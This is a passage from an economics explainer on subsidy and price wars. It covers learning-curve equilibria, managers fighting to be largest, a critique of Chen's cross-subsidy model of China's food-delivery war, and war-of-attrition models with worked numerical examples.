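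Either motive can also be negative. If winning a sale would start a period of very fierce competition, the firm may be better off without the sale, and it then charges more than it would if it ignored the future. The fat-cat effect makes a larger rival less aggressive, which similarly reduces the motive to deny that rival customers.

The advantage-denying motive disappears if firms choose quantities instead of prices. When A lowers its price, some of B's buyers move to A, so B makes fewer sales and learns less. When the firms choose quantities, A takes B's quantity as given. If A brings ten more units to market, the price falls until buyers take them all, but B still sells as many units as it planned and gains the same experience. A can still lower its own costs by producing more, so the advantage-building motive remains. Delivery apps choose prices and vouchers, so the price-setting version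 describes them better.

### One market, two very different outcomes

To see how much these motives matter, Besanko and colleagues computed equilibria for a market in which both firms start without experience and differ only in what they have sold so far. The firms use Markov strategies, so the past affects their decisions only through both firms' current experience. Buyers can also choose an outside product priced at 10. After each sale, a firm may leave if it could get more for its assets than staying is worth. The amount it could get varies randomly between 0 and 3. The discount factor is about 0.95.

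They found three equilibria for this market. The table compares the most aggressive with the most accommodating, and the third lies between them. Costs and demand are the same in both columns.

| | Aggressive equilibrium | Accommodative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price of both firms | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's price after the first sale | 0.08 | 5.34 |
| Follower's price after the first sale | 3.63 | 6.29 |
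| Follower's chance of leaving, per period, while it makes no sale | 0.22 | 0 |
| Most likely long-run outcome | one firm | two equal firms |
| Average long-run price | 8.26 | 5.24 |

In the aggressive equilibrium, each firm offers the first buyer almost 35 to take a product that costs 10 to make. The firm that makes the sale then charges 0.08 for a unit that costs 7.50. At the prices in the table, the follower has about a 3 per cent chance of winning the next buyer, and a 22 per cent chance of leaving in each period without a sale. After three such periods, it is more likely than not to have left. Once the follower is gone, the leader raises its price to 8.62, and no new firm enters.

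The follower can escape by making a single sale, after which it may survive for good. But this rarely happens, and the market ends up with one firm about nine times in ten.

The leader prices low both to learn and to keep the follower from making its first sale. Even a leader whose costs have reached their minimum of 3.25 charges no more than 1.24 while the follower has yet to make a sale. This leader has nothing left to learn, so its only reason to sell at a loss is to prevent that first sale.

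In the accommodative equilibrium, the follower never leaves, and the leader's cost advantage disappears as the follower catches up. Both firms eventually charge 5.24, about 2 above cost. But even here, a leader whose rival has not yet made a sale sells its first four units at a loss. Selling below cost at the start therefore does not show that a firm expects its rival to leave.

Over the whole life of the market, buyers do only slightly worse in the aggressive equilibrium. Their total discounted gains are 104, compared with 109, because the subsidies to early buyers make up for much of the higher prices that later buyers pay to a monopolist. In the long run, buyers do much worse, gaining 2.0 a period compared with 5.5.

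Besanko and colleagues do not claim that these numbers describe any particular industry. But aggressive equilibria can occur even when costs fall by only 1 per cent for each doubling of experience, provided that buyers see the products as close substitutes. They are more common when firms learn faster, when products are more alike and when a departing firm can recover more from its assets.

The model has only two firms. A third could weaken the incentive to drive a rival out, because the firm that cut its price would bear the cost while the other survivor shared the benefit. Each might then prefer to let the other cut prices.

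### Expectations decide which outcome occurs

The gap between monopoly and duopoly profits explains the opening price of −34.78. With costs at their minimum, a monopolist earns about 4.3 a period, and each of two equal firms earns about 1. Discounted over an endless future, these profits are worth about 90 and 21. A firm that expects the first sale to decide who survives will therefore accept a large loss to make it.

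That expectation is self-fulfilling. If both firms think a follower will probably leave, a lead is very valuable, and the leader cuts its price, even at a loss, to protect it. The follower then has little chance of a sale and little reason to stay, so it probably does leave. If both firms instead expect the follower to stay and catch up, a lead is temporary and not worth such a loss. Prices remain moderate, and the follower stays.

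An observer therefore cannot predict which war will occur from costs and demand alone. For some other combinations of costs and demand, Besanko and colleagues found as many as 221 equilibria, though many of them lead to broadly similar outcomes. Their search covered only equilibria in which the two firms follow the same strategy, and their method can miss some of those. The theory also requires firms to share an expectation that events then bear out, but does not explain how they come to share it. A firm's managers' beliefs about their rival's staying power would be better evidence of which equilibrium they were in than their opening prices.

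In the accommodative equilibrium, neither firm expects to be the only one left, but both still compete for every buyer, so it is not a truce. It also needs no threat of punishment, unlike the peaceful equilibrium in the first section.

### Fighting to be first

Some managers also want their firm to be the largest for its own sake. *We're Number 1* (Cabral, 2014 working paper; published in *Management Science* in 2018) cites a CNN report that General Motors kept first place by cutting car prices until the cars were unprofitable. Such reports do not show how common this motive is. Cabral assumes it instead of deriving it, and asks what would follow.

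Two firms share a fixed number of customers, say 100. In each period, one customer, picked at random, reconsiders which firm to buy from. The managers of the larger firm receive an extra benefit θ, those of the smaller firm lose θ, and in a tie neither group gains or loses. This benefit is purely psychological and brings the shareholders no money. The model has no network effects or learning, and the firms use Markov strategies.

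Each firm lowers its price by the amount it expects to gain from winning the next customer. That gain is the slope of its value function, which gives the firm's worth to its managers at each market share. When a firm has 80 of 100 customers, one more or one fewer doesn't change which firm is first, so the slope is gentle. The slope is steepest when each firm has 50, because the next customer decides which firm is first, so both cut their prices.

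In Cabral's numerical example, θ is 1 and the ordinary price is about 1.25. If the managers care almost only about the present, the price falls to about 0.25 when the firms have equal shares. The total benefit from leadership is always zero, since one firm gains what the other loses, but the managers still give up profit to compete for it.

When managers care about the future, their fear of such a war also affects prices when there isn't one. Cabral proves that, if they give the future some small weight, a firm with 49 of the 100 customers is worse off than one with 48. The extra customer brings none of the benefits of leadership but makes the leader cut its price. The smaller firm therefore has a reason not to grow, so it charges more than it otherwise would. The leader charges less near the threshold and usually pulls ahead again.

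In a simulation with a discount factor of 0.9, the market spends most of its time with a clear leader and fairly high prices. Occasionally the firms' shares come close together by chance, and a price war starts. It ends when one firm, usually the old leader, has moved far enough ahead. The two firms' prices fall and rise together, so an outsider could easily think that a secret agreement had collapsed and been repaired.

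A firm that stops subsidising alone when market shares are nearly equal risks letting its rival take first place. When shares are further apart, prices are already high, so the firm has little subsidy to stop. A price war can also occur when only one firm's managers care about leadership. If A's managers do and B's do not, B still cuts its price near equal shares because it would lose profit if it slid into a war with A.

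The result depends on leadership being a sharp threshold. If the managers' benefit grows gradually with market share, the price cuts are smaller and cover a wider range of shares. If it grows evenly over the whole range, prices are lower everywhere. The pattern also changes if it is buyers who prefer the leading firm. In that case, when firms care little about the future, the leader charges more than its rival and still sells more.

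Shareholders may even gain from managers who want to be first. Price wars cost them money, but the fear of war keeps the smaller firm's prices high the rest of the time. If the discount factor is high enough, this benefit can outweigh the cost at some market shares. However, Cabral suggests that if each firm's shareholders could choose how ambitious their managers should be, they might face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both firms could end up with managers who fight for first place, and both groups of shareholders would be poorer than if neither firm had hired such managers.

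## Can a subsidy war last for ever if neither firm expects the other to leave?

A subsidy can also pay off outside the market in which a firm offers it. Someone who orders lunch through an app may later use the same app to book a hotel or take out a loan. If these other businesses earn enough from each customer, the firm can sell lunch below cost for ever, even if its rival never leaves. Chen explains China's delivery war this way. The idea is sound, but Chen's proofs fail, and the main argument works only after a change to the model's assumptions.

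### Chen's model

An incumbent and an entrant compete in one market, such as food delivery. The incumbent has no other business, but the entrant has others that earn more as its share of delivery grows. If it also makes loans, for example, people's delivery orders help it judge who will repay.

In Chen's model, both firms choose a posted price and a subsidy in each period. Chen argues that competition pushes posted prices down to cost, so the firms compete only through subsidies. Customers move gradually towards the firm that pays more, and an incumbent whose share falls below a minimum becomes worthless. Chen concludes that both firms subsidise for ever if an extra customer brings the entrant enough profit elsewhere. The entrant subsidises to earn that profit, and the incumbent does so to keep its share above the minimum.

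Proposition 7 in the paper is about an incumbent that stops alone for one period. Write *m* for the incumbent's share of the market, *s* for its subsidy per customer and *V(m)* for the present worth of its profits when its share is *m*. If it pays nothing for one period, it loses a share *d*, which is larger when the entrant's subsidy is larger. Stopping is unprofitable when

s × m < δ[V(m) − V(m − d)].

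The left side is the money the incumbent saves. The right side is the fall in its value from having fewer customers, discounted because it comes a period later. This is the same comparison as the one-month test in the worked example, but for the whole firm instead of each customer.

### Why the incumbent would stop

The proposition is that the incumbent keeps paying if the inequality holds. Chen does not check whether the inequality can hold, and under the model's assumptions it cannot.

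The incumbent sells at cost before any subsidy and has no other business, so, as explained earlier, it can do no better than break even, by paying no subsidy. That is true at every market share, so *V* is zero whether the incumbent has 60 per cent of the market or 20 per cent. Both values in the square brackets are zero, and the inequality becomes

s × m < 0.

For an incumbent with half the market and a subsidy of 6, this would require 3 to be less than 0.

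The minimum share doesn't help, because an incumbent's value is zero both above and below it, so the incumbent loses nothing by falling below.

The argument still fails if *V* stands for the value of continuing to pay the subsidies, instead of the value of the incumbent's best plan. *V* would then be negative. It could be even lower at a smaller share, if a firm that has fallen behind has to subsidise more heavily, and in that case stopping for one period might lose money. But the incumbent would still gain by stopping for good, since that would end its losses. By the one-shot deviation principle, there must then be some market share at which stopping for a single period pays.

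The same difficulty appears in Chen's simulation of the delivery market, which runs for 50 quarters, or twelve and a half years. The incumbent's losses mount, but it never leaves and keeps paying to defend a position that earns it nothing.

The claim that posted prices fall to cost is also wrong. In the model, customers respond to a price only in the next period. An incumbent that charged 10 above cost for one period would earn 10 from every customer it already had, and the customers it then lost would have been worth nothing to it. Chen's proof covers how the rival would respond to a higher price, but not whether the higher price would be profitable.

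### Other errors in the proofs

The equation for market share has the subsidies the wrong way round. It adds the entrant's subsidy to the incumbent's share and subtracts the incumbent's own, so a firm that stopped subsidising would gain customers. Proposition 7 uses the opposite sign, which suggests a slip, but correcting it invalidates another proof. Chen argues that market shares stabilise because the incumbent raises its subsidy as it grows, while the entrant lowers its own. Under the corrected equation, this would bring the incumbent still more customers and move the shares further apart.

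Chen's formula for the best subsidy doesn't follow from the condition it is meant to come from. Raising the subsidy by 1 costs the incumbent 1 per customer, or *m* in total, so at the best subsidy *m* should equal the discounted gain from the extra share. Chen instead sets the subsidy itself equal to that gain. The entrant's formula also includes the outside profit that an extra customer brings in this period, even though a subsidy paid now attracts customers only in the next. The proof that both firms subsidise relies on this formula.

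According to one theorem, the model has exactly one equilibrium. Its proof uses a method for a single decision-maker, but in this model each firm's best plan depends on the other's. Yet a later proposition, about subsidies jumping from low to high, relies on the model having several solutions. If the model has a low-subsidy equilibrium as well as a high-subsidy one, the firms need not be trapped in the war. The market that Besanko and colleagues studied similarly had both aggressive and accommodative equilibria.

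Chen also gives two figures from Chinese ride-hailing for the minimum viable share, about 15 per cent in the description of the model and 35 per cent in the simulation. ProMarket quotes estimates by the research company iResearch for the last quarter of 2025, which put Meituan at 48 per cent of food delivery, Alibaba's Ele.me at 33 and JD.com at 19. Ele.me and JD.com were still operating below 35 per cent, though this does not prove that they could have survived at those shares without a rich parent company.

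Chen posted the paper on 10 January 2026. Chen's entry in RePEc, an index of economics research, lists no journal version and no papers that cite it.

### Repairing the argument

The argument works if the incumbent's customers are worth something to it. In the worked example, each customer brought in a margin of 10 a month before the subsidy. Suppose instead that the firm sells delivery at cost and earns this 10 in its other businesses. A subsidy of 6 then means selling delivery for 6 below cost. The firm still earns 4 a month from each customer overall, so a customer is worth 40, as before.

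Suppose the incumbent has 50 of the market's 100 customers. If it stops subsidising for a month, it saves 6 × 50 = 300 but loses a fifth of its customers, or 10 people, which costs it 0.9 × 10 × 40 = 360. Since 300 is less than 360, Chen's inequality holds. The general condition from the worked example also applies if *a* now stands for the monthly profit per customer from all sources, before the subsidy. With the example's other numbers, a permanent subsidy of 6 requires *a* to be above 9.33.

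Two such firms could sell below cost for ever, even if neither expected the other to leave. Each would lose money by stopping alone, though each would earn 10 per customer instead of 4 if both stopped.

Chen's condition for extending the results to such an incumbent, that the entrant's outside profits be sufficiently larger, is backwards. The incumbent keeps paying because of its own profit, and a larger gap between that profit and the entrant's makes the war harder to sustain. An incumbent that earns only 5 a month from a customer will not pay 6 for ever, even if the entrant would earn 50 from the same customer.

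The incumbent can also value its customers because it expects to charge them more later, as did the firm that paid 12 a month while it waited for a truce. But that firm kept fighting only because it expected the war to end, so this version of the repair can't support the claim that the war is permanent.

Even with outside profits, the calculation above covers only an evenly split market. In the model, the number of customers a firm loses by stopping depends on its rival's subsidy, not on its own size. If both firms pay 6 and the incumbent has 70 customers instead of 50, stopping still loses it 10 customers, worth 360, but saves it 420. It would therefore gain by stopping alone, as would any firm with more than 60 of the 100 customers. Chen puts Meituan's share before the war at 67 per cent, which is above that threshold.

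The numbers are illustrative, but they fit Beggs and Klemperer's finding that the larger firm charges more. In a complete equilibrium, the larger firm would probably offer a smaller subsidy, which would change how much a customer is worth to each firm. The inequality for a single share is not enough to determine those subsidies.

### Other models of cross-market subsidy

Other papers show in different ways that profits on one product can pay for losses on another. *Competitive cross‐subsidization* (Chen and Rey, 2019), whose first author is Zhijun Chen, not the Liang Chen of the platform paper, studies shops that are each better at supplying different products. Some customers buy everything in one shop, while others buy each product from the shop that is better at supplying it.

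Suppose shop A can supply bread for 6 and milk for 10, and shop B can supply bread for 10 and milk for 6. Competition for customers who buy both products at one shop pushes the combined price down to the combined cost of 16. Shop A can charge 7 for bread and 9 for milk, and shop B can charge 9 for bread and 7 for milk. Each shop sells its weaker product at 1 below cost and breaks even on one-stop customers. People who visit both shops buy each product for 7, paying 14 in total, and each shop earns 1 from them. Neither shop needs the other to close, and each benefits when the other charges a low price for the product it supplies more cheaply, because that price attracts people who buy from both shops.

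Chen and Rey also find that a ban on selling below cost would raise the firms' profits, but customers who shop in one place would pay more. In the example, shop A would have to charge at least 10 for milk. As in a subsidy war, the shops would be better off if both stopped selling below cost.

*Ecosystem Competition*, a study of the video-game industry, examines console makers that also earn money when players buy games. In its model, this extra income makes them compete harder for players and subsidise them more. Similarly, in the repaired delivery example, if outside profit rises from 10 to 13 per customer, the largest subsidy at which a firm loses money by stopping alone rises from 6.43 to 8.36.

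The outside profit also depends on whether a firm can steer its customers to its other products. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2024), in *A Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, model firms that use a sale or data from one market to steer people towards what they sell in another. In their model, a firm that leads the market where people start their online journeys has a strong reason to offer services in the markets they visit next. Two delivery firms of the same size may therefore value a new customer very differently.

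### Do the other markets bring in enough?

Dominant Chinese platforms earn higher margins than their American counterparts in Chen's own comparison, although the paper sets out to explain why they earn lower ones. The leading delivery company has a total margin of 10 per cent in China and 1 per cent in the United States. In ride-hailing, the figures are 15 and 4 per cent.

The model also predicts that both firms lose money on delivery itself. But Chen's breakdown of Meituan's results for 2024, the year before JD.com entered, puts delivery's profit at 13 per cent of revenue. The breakdown is doubtful, because Chen attributes it to Meituan's annual report, and Meituan has combined delivery with in-store services and travel in its accounts since 2022. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* puts the combined business's 2024 profit at 52.4 billion yuan, while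 Chen gives 47.6 billion.

The last separate figures, for 2021, show more clearly how one activity paid for another. In *美团被撞了一下腰*, a review of the company's accounts, Eastland (2026) calculates that Meituan lost 14 billion yuan on carrying 14.4 billion orders, or about 1 yuan each. Commissions, advertising and related services made a profit of 20.2 billion, so the delivery business as a whole made 6.2 billion, a margin of 6.4 per cent. In-store services and travel had a margin of 43.3 per cent, and Eastland argues that delivery brought them customers. Meituan charged less than cost for carrying a meal, but a typical order made money once the restaurant's payments were included. This cross-subsidy is weaker than the one the model predicts, in which delivery permanently loses money.

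These figures also make Meituan a poor match for a model in which the incumbent has no other business. Chen lists Meituan's payment, lending and advertising operations, and Meituan reports that its membership scheme helps it sell other services to delivery customers. The repaired model, in which the incumbent has outside profits, therefore fits Meituan better.

Chen cites the fact that no firm had moderated its subsidies six months after JD.com's entry as evidence that the war is permanent. Six months is too short to tell a permanent war from a long temporary one, and JD.com had already reduced its spending by the third quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *China's food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14B* (2025). A year later, its delivery losses had fallen by more than half and its subsidy per order was clearly lower, according to the business news site Caixin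 (财新网) in *京东集团三季度营收增长3.5% 京东外卖、海外等新业务收入“砍半”* (2026). Alibaba aims to make its fast-delivery business as a whole profitable in its 2029 financial year, according to a summary in China Digital Retail Report's *Thoughts on Alibaba’s Instant Retail*, so it does not intend to rely on other markets to cover delivery losses for ever.

Alibaba's results also give some idea of how much those other markets contributed. In August 2025, Alibaba said that fast delivery had contributed to a 25 per cent rise in monthly consumers on Taobao, its main shopping app. Consumer numbers were still growing at a double-digit rate in the December quarter, but Alibaba's customer management revenue, mostly merchants' advertising fees and commission, grew by only 1 per cent. That revenue fell by 7 per cent in the June quarter of 2026, according to Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), though it would have risen by 1 per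 cent without a change in how the company accounted for a new marketing scheme.

So far, revenue from merchants has grown little, even though many more people use the app. But Alibaba attributes the slow growth to weaker trade on its shopping platforms, and this revenue might have fallen without the new users. Estimating what a delivery customer is worth outside delivery would require comparing what people spend on Taobao after joining through a delivery offer with what similar people spend who had no such offer.

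## What if each firm is waiting for the other to give in?

Most of the firms in the examples so far kept subsidising because it was in their interest, even against a rival that would never stop. A firm may also keep fighting a price war it would do better to leave, because it thinks its rival might leave first.

Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, gives the example of Borders and Barnes & Noble, two American bookshop chains that lost customers to Amazon in the 2000s. Borders made losses from 2006 until its bankruptcy in 2011, but it closed few of its large shops. It had 528 in 2005 and 511 in 2009. Takahashi argues that each chain was trying to outlast the other because the survivor would take over many of the loser's customers. The bank Credit Suisse expected Barnes & Noble to win more than half of the business that Borders left behind.

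When each firm is waiting for the other to give in, the two are in a war of attrition. Economists took this model from evolutionary biology, where it described conflicts between animals (Levin, 2004, *Wars of Attrition*, lecture notes).

### A war that costs as much as the prize

Suppose each of two firms loses *c* a month while both stay in the market. When one gives in, it stops losing money and gets nothing more, while the other wins a prize worth *v*. This example leaves out discounting because it doesn't change the main point.

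If B knew that A would give in on 1 June, B would wait until then. A would be better off giving in straight away and saving the money. A real fight therefore requires each firm to be unsure when the other will give in, and each must be as willing to stay as to leave. If the rival gives in at a rate of *r* per month, one more month of fighting costs *c* and brings in *rv* on average. These are equal when

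r = c/v.

With a cost of 10 million a month and a prize of 240 million, each firm gives in at a rate of 1/24 a month. Their combined rate is 1/12, so the war lasts 12 months on average. Together the firms lose 20 million a month, or an average of 240 million over the war, which equals the prize. On average, the winner ends up 120 million better off and the loser 120 million worse off. At the outset, each firm expects to gain nothing, the same as if it had left on the first day.

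In this equilibrium, neither firm becomes more likely to give in as its losses mount, because it can't recover that money whatever it does next, and the prize is as large as before. About one such war in seven would last at least two years, and firms still fighting at that point should still expect another 12 months.

The same game has equilibria with no war at all. If A is certain that B will fight on, A should give in at once, so B never has to pay for a war. The roles can also be reversed. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found all the equilibria of a general version of this game. In an example like this one, they form a continuous range. One firm gives in at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both firms then give in at the constant rates. If that probability is 30 per cent, the war lasts 8.4 months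 on average.

Unlike the earlier threat to give meals away for ever, B's threat to fight can be credible. If A unexpectedly stays, the firms can move to the equilibrium in which both fight, where B is willing to continue. The model therefore doesn't predict which firm will win or how long the war will last.

It also gives a strange answer when the firms are unequal. Suppose fighting costs A 10 million a month and B 20 million, for the same prize of 240 million. To keep B willing to fight, A must give in at a rate of 20/240, or 1/12, a month. To keep A willing, B need only give in at a rate of 1/24. The war lasts eight months on average, and B, the weaker firm, wins two times out of three. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky". The result follows because each firm's rate has to balance its rival's costs instead of its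 own, but it is hard to believe as a prediction.

### Waiting for the other to begin a truce

Two firms fight over who leaves only if the market is too small for both. In *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026), both firms stay if two can make a profit, and both leave if even one can't. They choose at random between staying and leaving only if a monopolist could make a profit but two firms could not.

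Both firms in the worked example make a profit during the war, so neither needs to leave, but each can still wait for the other to stop subsidising. A customer brings in 10 a month without the subsidy of 6, the discount factor is 0.9, and a firm that stops alone loses a fifth of its customers from the next month. Now suppose that whenever one firm stops, the other answers with a truce from the next month on, and the customers then stay where they are.

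If the firms are equally large, the first to stop gets, per original customer,

10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 82.

The other firm earns only 4 in that month, but begins the truce with a fifth more customers, and gets

4 + 0.9 × 1.2 × 100 = 112.

If both stop in the same month, each gets 100. Each firm would much rather stop first than fight for ever, which is worth only 40, but would prefer the other to stop first.

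In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm stops with some probability *p* every month. Write *W* for what a customer is worth at the start of a month of war. A firm that stops gets 100 if the rival stops too and 82 if it does not. A firm that carries on gets 112 if the rival stops, and otherwise earns 4 and faces the same choice a month later. Both options must be worth *W*:

W = 100p + 82(1 − p)

W = 112p + (1 − p)(4 + 0.9W).

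The solution is *p* ≈ 0.139 and *W* ≈ 84.5. Carrying on for a month gains a firm 12 if the rival stops and costs it about 1.9 if the rival does not, so even a small chance that the rival will stop makes waiting worthwhile.

The probability that neither firm stops subsidising in a given month is 0.861², or about 0.74. On average, 2.9 months of war pass before a month in which at least one firm stops. Both firms know that peace would follow if either stopped, but they still wait, and the delay costs each of them about 15 per customer compared with an immediate truce.

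As before, in some equilibria one particular firm stops at once. It gets 82 and its rival gets 112, for a total of 194, compared with 169 when both wait. Together, the firms would do better if they could agree on the order, but each wants the other to stop first.

The length of the war depends heavily on how many customers the first to stop would lose.

| Customers lost by the first to stop | Value to the first to stop | Value to the other | Chance that each firm stops in a month | Average months of war before a stop |
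|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 103 | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 82 | 112 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 73 | 121 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

If the first firm to stop would lose fewer than one customer in fifteen, both firms stop immediately, because the customers gained by waiting no longer make up for a month of subsidies. Firms wait in a similar way in Maskin and Tirole's price-war model, which economists apply to petrol stations.

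Waiting can even be profitable in itself. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, consider two shops that bought their stock before its cost rose. Each still makes a profit at the old price, and if one raises its price, the other sells more. But the shop that waits sells out sooner and may disappoint customers who come for the low price it still advertises. In equilibrium, each shop picks the date of its price rise at random. This result depends on the shops fixing their dates in advance, whereas a firm that can change a voucher overnight can reconsider every day.

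### When neither firm knows how strong the other is

Firms rarely know exactly what a price war is costing their rival. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) model a war in which each firm knows its own costs but not the other's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is that its costs are low, so each firm becomes more pessimistic as the war goes on.

An example shows how this works. Keep the prize of 240 million, and suppose that each firm's monthly cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20 million. Firms with high costs give in first. Write *x* for the highest cost that a firm still in the market can have. A firm with exactly that cost is indifferent between staying and leaving when

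x = 240 × (−x′/x),

where x′ is the rate at which *x* changes, and −x′/x is the rate at which the rival gives in. Starting from 20, the solution after *t* months is x = 240/(12 + t). A firm with a cost of 20 million therefore gives in at once, one with 15 million after four months, one with 10 million after a year and one with 5 million after three years.

The average war still lasts 12 months. But the firm with lower costs now always wins, and the two firms together spend 120 million on average instead of 240 million. The rate at which the rival gives in also falls over time, from 1/12 a month at the start to 1/24 after a year, so a war that has already lasted a long time is likely to continue for longer than a new one.

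This is the symmetric equilibrium, and others may exist in which one firm is more aggressive simply because both expect it to be. Fudenberg and Tirole obtain a single equilibrium by assuming that each firm might have costs so low that it would stay for ever whatever its rival did. Without such an assumption, the game generally has a continuous range of equilibria, as Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*.

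### Does the weaker firm give in at once?

Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) show that in a declining market, a firm that is going to lose can give in without a fight, as common sense suggests it should. If both firms have the same unit costs, the larger one leaves first, which might not be expected. For example, suppose a small firm could survive alone in the shrinking market for ten years and a large one for only seven. The small firm knows that the large one must leave by the seventh year, so it will hold on as that date approaches. The large firm can foresee this, so it leaves as soon as the market can no longer support both.

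Myatt reaches an even stronger conclusion when each firm is uncertain how much the prize is worth to the other. To rule out the extra equilibria, Myatt adds a small complication to the game, such as a distant time limit or a slight chance that a firm will be unable to leave. As the complication becomes negligible, the firm that seems weaker beforehand almost always gives in at once, even if it is actually stronger. Firms would then have good reason to spend money on looking strong. But the firms fight if the complication is not very small, or if they seem almost equally strong.

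Economists also disagree about what happens when business conditions change unpredictably. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) models two firms whose profits depend on the same conditions. Either firm can leave and take an outside payoff, such as the proceeds from selling its assets. For both to choose at random when to leave, they would have to be indifferent between staying and leaving under the same conditions, which is impossible if their outside payoffs differ even slightly. One firm leaves when conditions fall to the point at which it would leave anyway, and neither fights in the hope of outlasting the other.

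Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call that conclusion "unwarranted". They allow a strategy that the earlier paper left out, in which a firm leaves with some probability each time conditions reach one exact level. In their example, the firm that would get less for its assets does this, and the other leaves for certain if conditions fall to a lower level. Both firms then have a reason to wait, provided that they would get similar enough amounts by leaving. Whether unequal firms can fight therefore depends on which strategies one allows.

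Décamps and colleagues admit that they have added to the number of equilibria. They suggest testing theirs by checking whether the firms' share prices move in opposite directions while both are still fighting, as their model predicts.

Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, give a simpler reason for a weaker firm to fight. Their model resembles a tug of war: a firm has to win a series of battles, and whichever firm spends more on a battle moves a step closer to victory. Losing now is worse than losing later, so even a firm with poor prospects may pay to delay its defeat. Spending tends to rise as either firm gets close to winning.

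If both firms are many battles from victory, both may spend nothing, because winning would cost more than the prize is worth. They then remain at peace without any threat of punishment. This may be why some rivals of very different strength leave each other alone.

### When market share decides who gives in

In the models with private costs, firms fight to find out which of them is stronger. Firms may also fight because their relative strength could change. In Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), two firms, A and B, both observe a changing state, such as market share. When the state moves in A's favour, fighting costs A less and B more.

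This game has only one equilibrium. Each firm gives in when the state becomes bad enough for it, and between those two points both firms strictly prefer to fight, because their luck may change. Suppose A gives in if its market share falls to 40 per cent, and B gives in if A's share rises to 60 per cent. If the share is as likely to rise as to fall and the firms do not discount the future, A's chance of winning from a share of 55 per cent is

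(55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 75 per cent.

If the share moves up or down by one percentage point each week, the war lasts an average of 75 weeks from that position and 100 weeks from an even split.

The weaker firm no longer has the advantage. If A's costs fall or its prize grows, A holds out until its market share falls further, and B gives in sooner. A war between equal firms also wastes less money. If the prize is 240 million, each firm's costs are 10 million a month and market share changes very slowly, the firms together spend about half the prize, and the war lasts about six months instead of 12.

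Gieczewski assumes that market share does not tend to return to the middle in order to prove that there is only one equilibrium. In Beggs and Klemperer's model of switching costs, market share did tend to return to the middle, because the larger firm charged more and lost its lead. Gieczewski's result therefore suits markets in which a lead tends to last or grow, such as those with strong network effects, better than markets in which the larger firm lets customers leave.

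Publishing both firms' accounts could end the war at once if they are fighting because neither knows the other's costs, but it would make no difference if they are fighting because market share might change. When costs are known and constant, a war is most likely to end early. In Gieczewski's model, however, few wars end early, because market share takes time to move far enough.

### Giving up part of the prize

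A firm may be able to give up part of the prize and fight for the rest, an option Gieczewski also considers. This helps only if it weakens the rival's will to fight more than the firm's own.

Suppose A and B are fighting over two cities. A values the eastern city at 150 and the western one at 90, and B values them the other way round. In the case above, with equal firms and a slow-moving market share, each can expect 60 after its costs. If A withdraws from the west, B gets that city and only the east remains in dispute. B values the east less than A does, so it gives in at once, and each firm ends up with 150.

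The withdrawal would fail if both firms valued each city at 120. The fight over the remaining city would still be even, and A could expect only 30 from it, half of what it could expect before withdrawing. Halving a subsidy everywhere is closer to this case, because it gives up customers that both firms value equally.

In Gieczewski's model, the firms know each other's strength, so a withdrawal reveals nothing about it. If B were unsure how long A could last, it might see A's withdrawal from one city as a sign of weakness and fight harder for the other.

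### When one firm would rather have the war

In the worked example, both firms prefer a truce to the war. But a firm may prefer the war if it expects its rival to leave the market, perhaps because the rival's owners need their money elsewhere.

Suppose the survivor would take over all the rival's customers and stop subsidising. If the firms are equally large, the survivor would have twice as many customers as before, worth 200 per original customer. Until the rival leaves, the firm earns 4 a month. If the rival leaves after *T* months, the war is worth

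40 + 160 × 0.9ᵀ

per original customer, compared with 100 for an immediate truce. A war that drives the rival out after nine months is worth 102, and one that takes ten months is worth 96. The firm should therefore refuse a truce if it is sure that the rival will be gone within nine months.

A firm is rarely sure when its rival will leave. If the rival has the same chance of leaving each month, the firm prefers the war when that chance is more than one in fifteen. At one in fifteen, the average wait is 15 months. This is longer than the nine months the firm would accept if it knew the exit date, because it gains more if the rival leaves some months earlier than average than it loses if the rival leaves the same number of months later.

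If the survivor could also raise its margin from 10 to 15, a firm would fight for up to 13 months against a rival that was certain to leave. The hope of a monopoly therefore makes a truce harder to reach, even when one is available immediately.

### The long purse

An old explanation for such wars is that the richer firm can afford to lose money for longer. Economists call this the long purse. In some of the models that Stańczak and Struski cite, a firm must give in when its money runs out.

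But if both firms know how much money the other has, the one with more should win without a fight. Suppose again that the prize is 240 million and fighting costs each firm 10 million a month, and that B has enough money for five months and A for twenty. A would have to spend at most 50 million to win 240 million, so it will certainly hold out. B can only lose money by fighting, so it gives in at once. B should also give in at once if it has enough money for 30 months and A has enough for 40. After six months, B would have 24 months' money left, and from then on A would be certain to hold out. B would have to give in then, and A would be willing to fight for six months to reach that point.

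Price wars should therefore occur mainly when firms do not know each other's resources, or when those resources can change. Gieczewski notes that two ride-hailing companies in a price war cannot know how much new capital they will be able to raise.

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, argue that a sound firm can run out of money because lenders cannot easily tell whether its poor results are genuine. If they could, a bank should be willing to lend B enough to survive the war whenever B would make a good profit afterwards, and A would gain nothing by fighting. But B's managers might be hiding profits or keeping them. A lender can protect itself by refusing more money to a firm that reports poor results, which gives the managers a reason to report good ones and repay the loan.

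The same rule gives a rich rival a reason to start a price war. By lowering B's profits, A can cause B's lender to withdraw. The lender could make the price war pointless by promising to keep funding B whatever its profits, but it could then no longer discipline B's managers by threatening to withdraw. It has to balance these two risks, and B may remain vulnerable to a price war.

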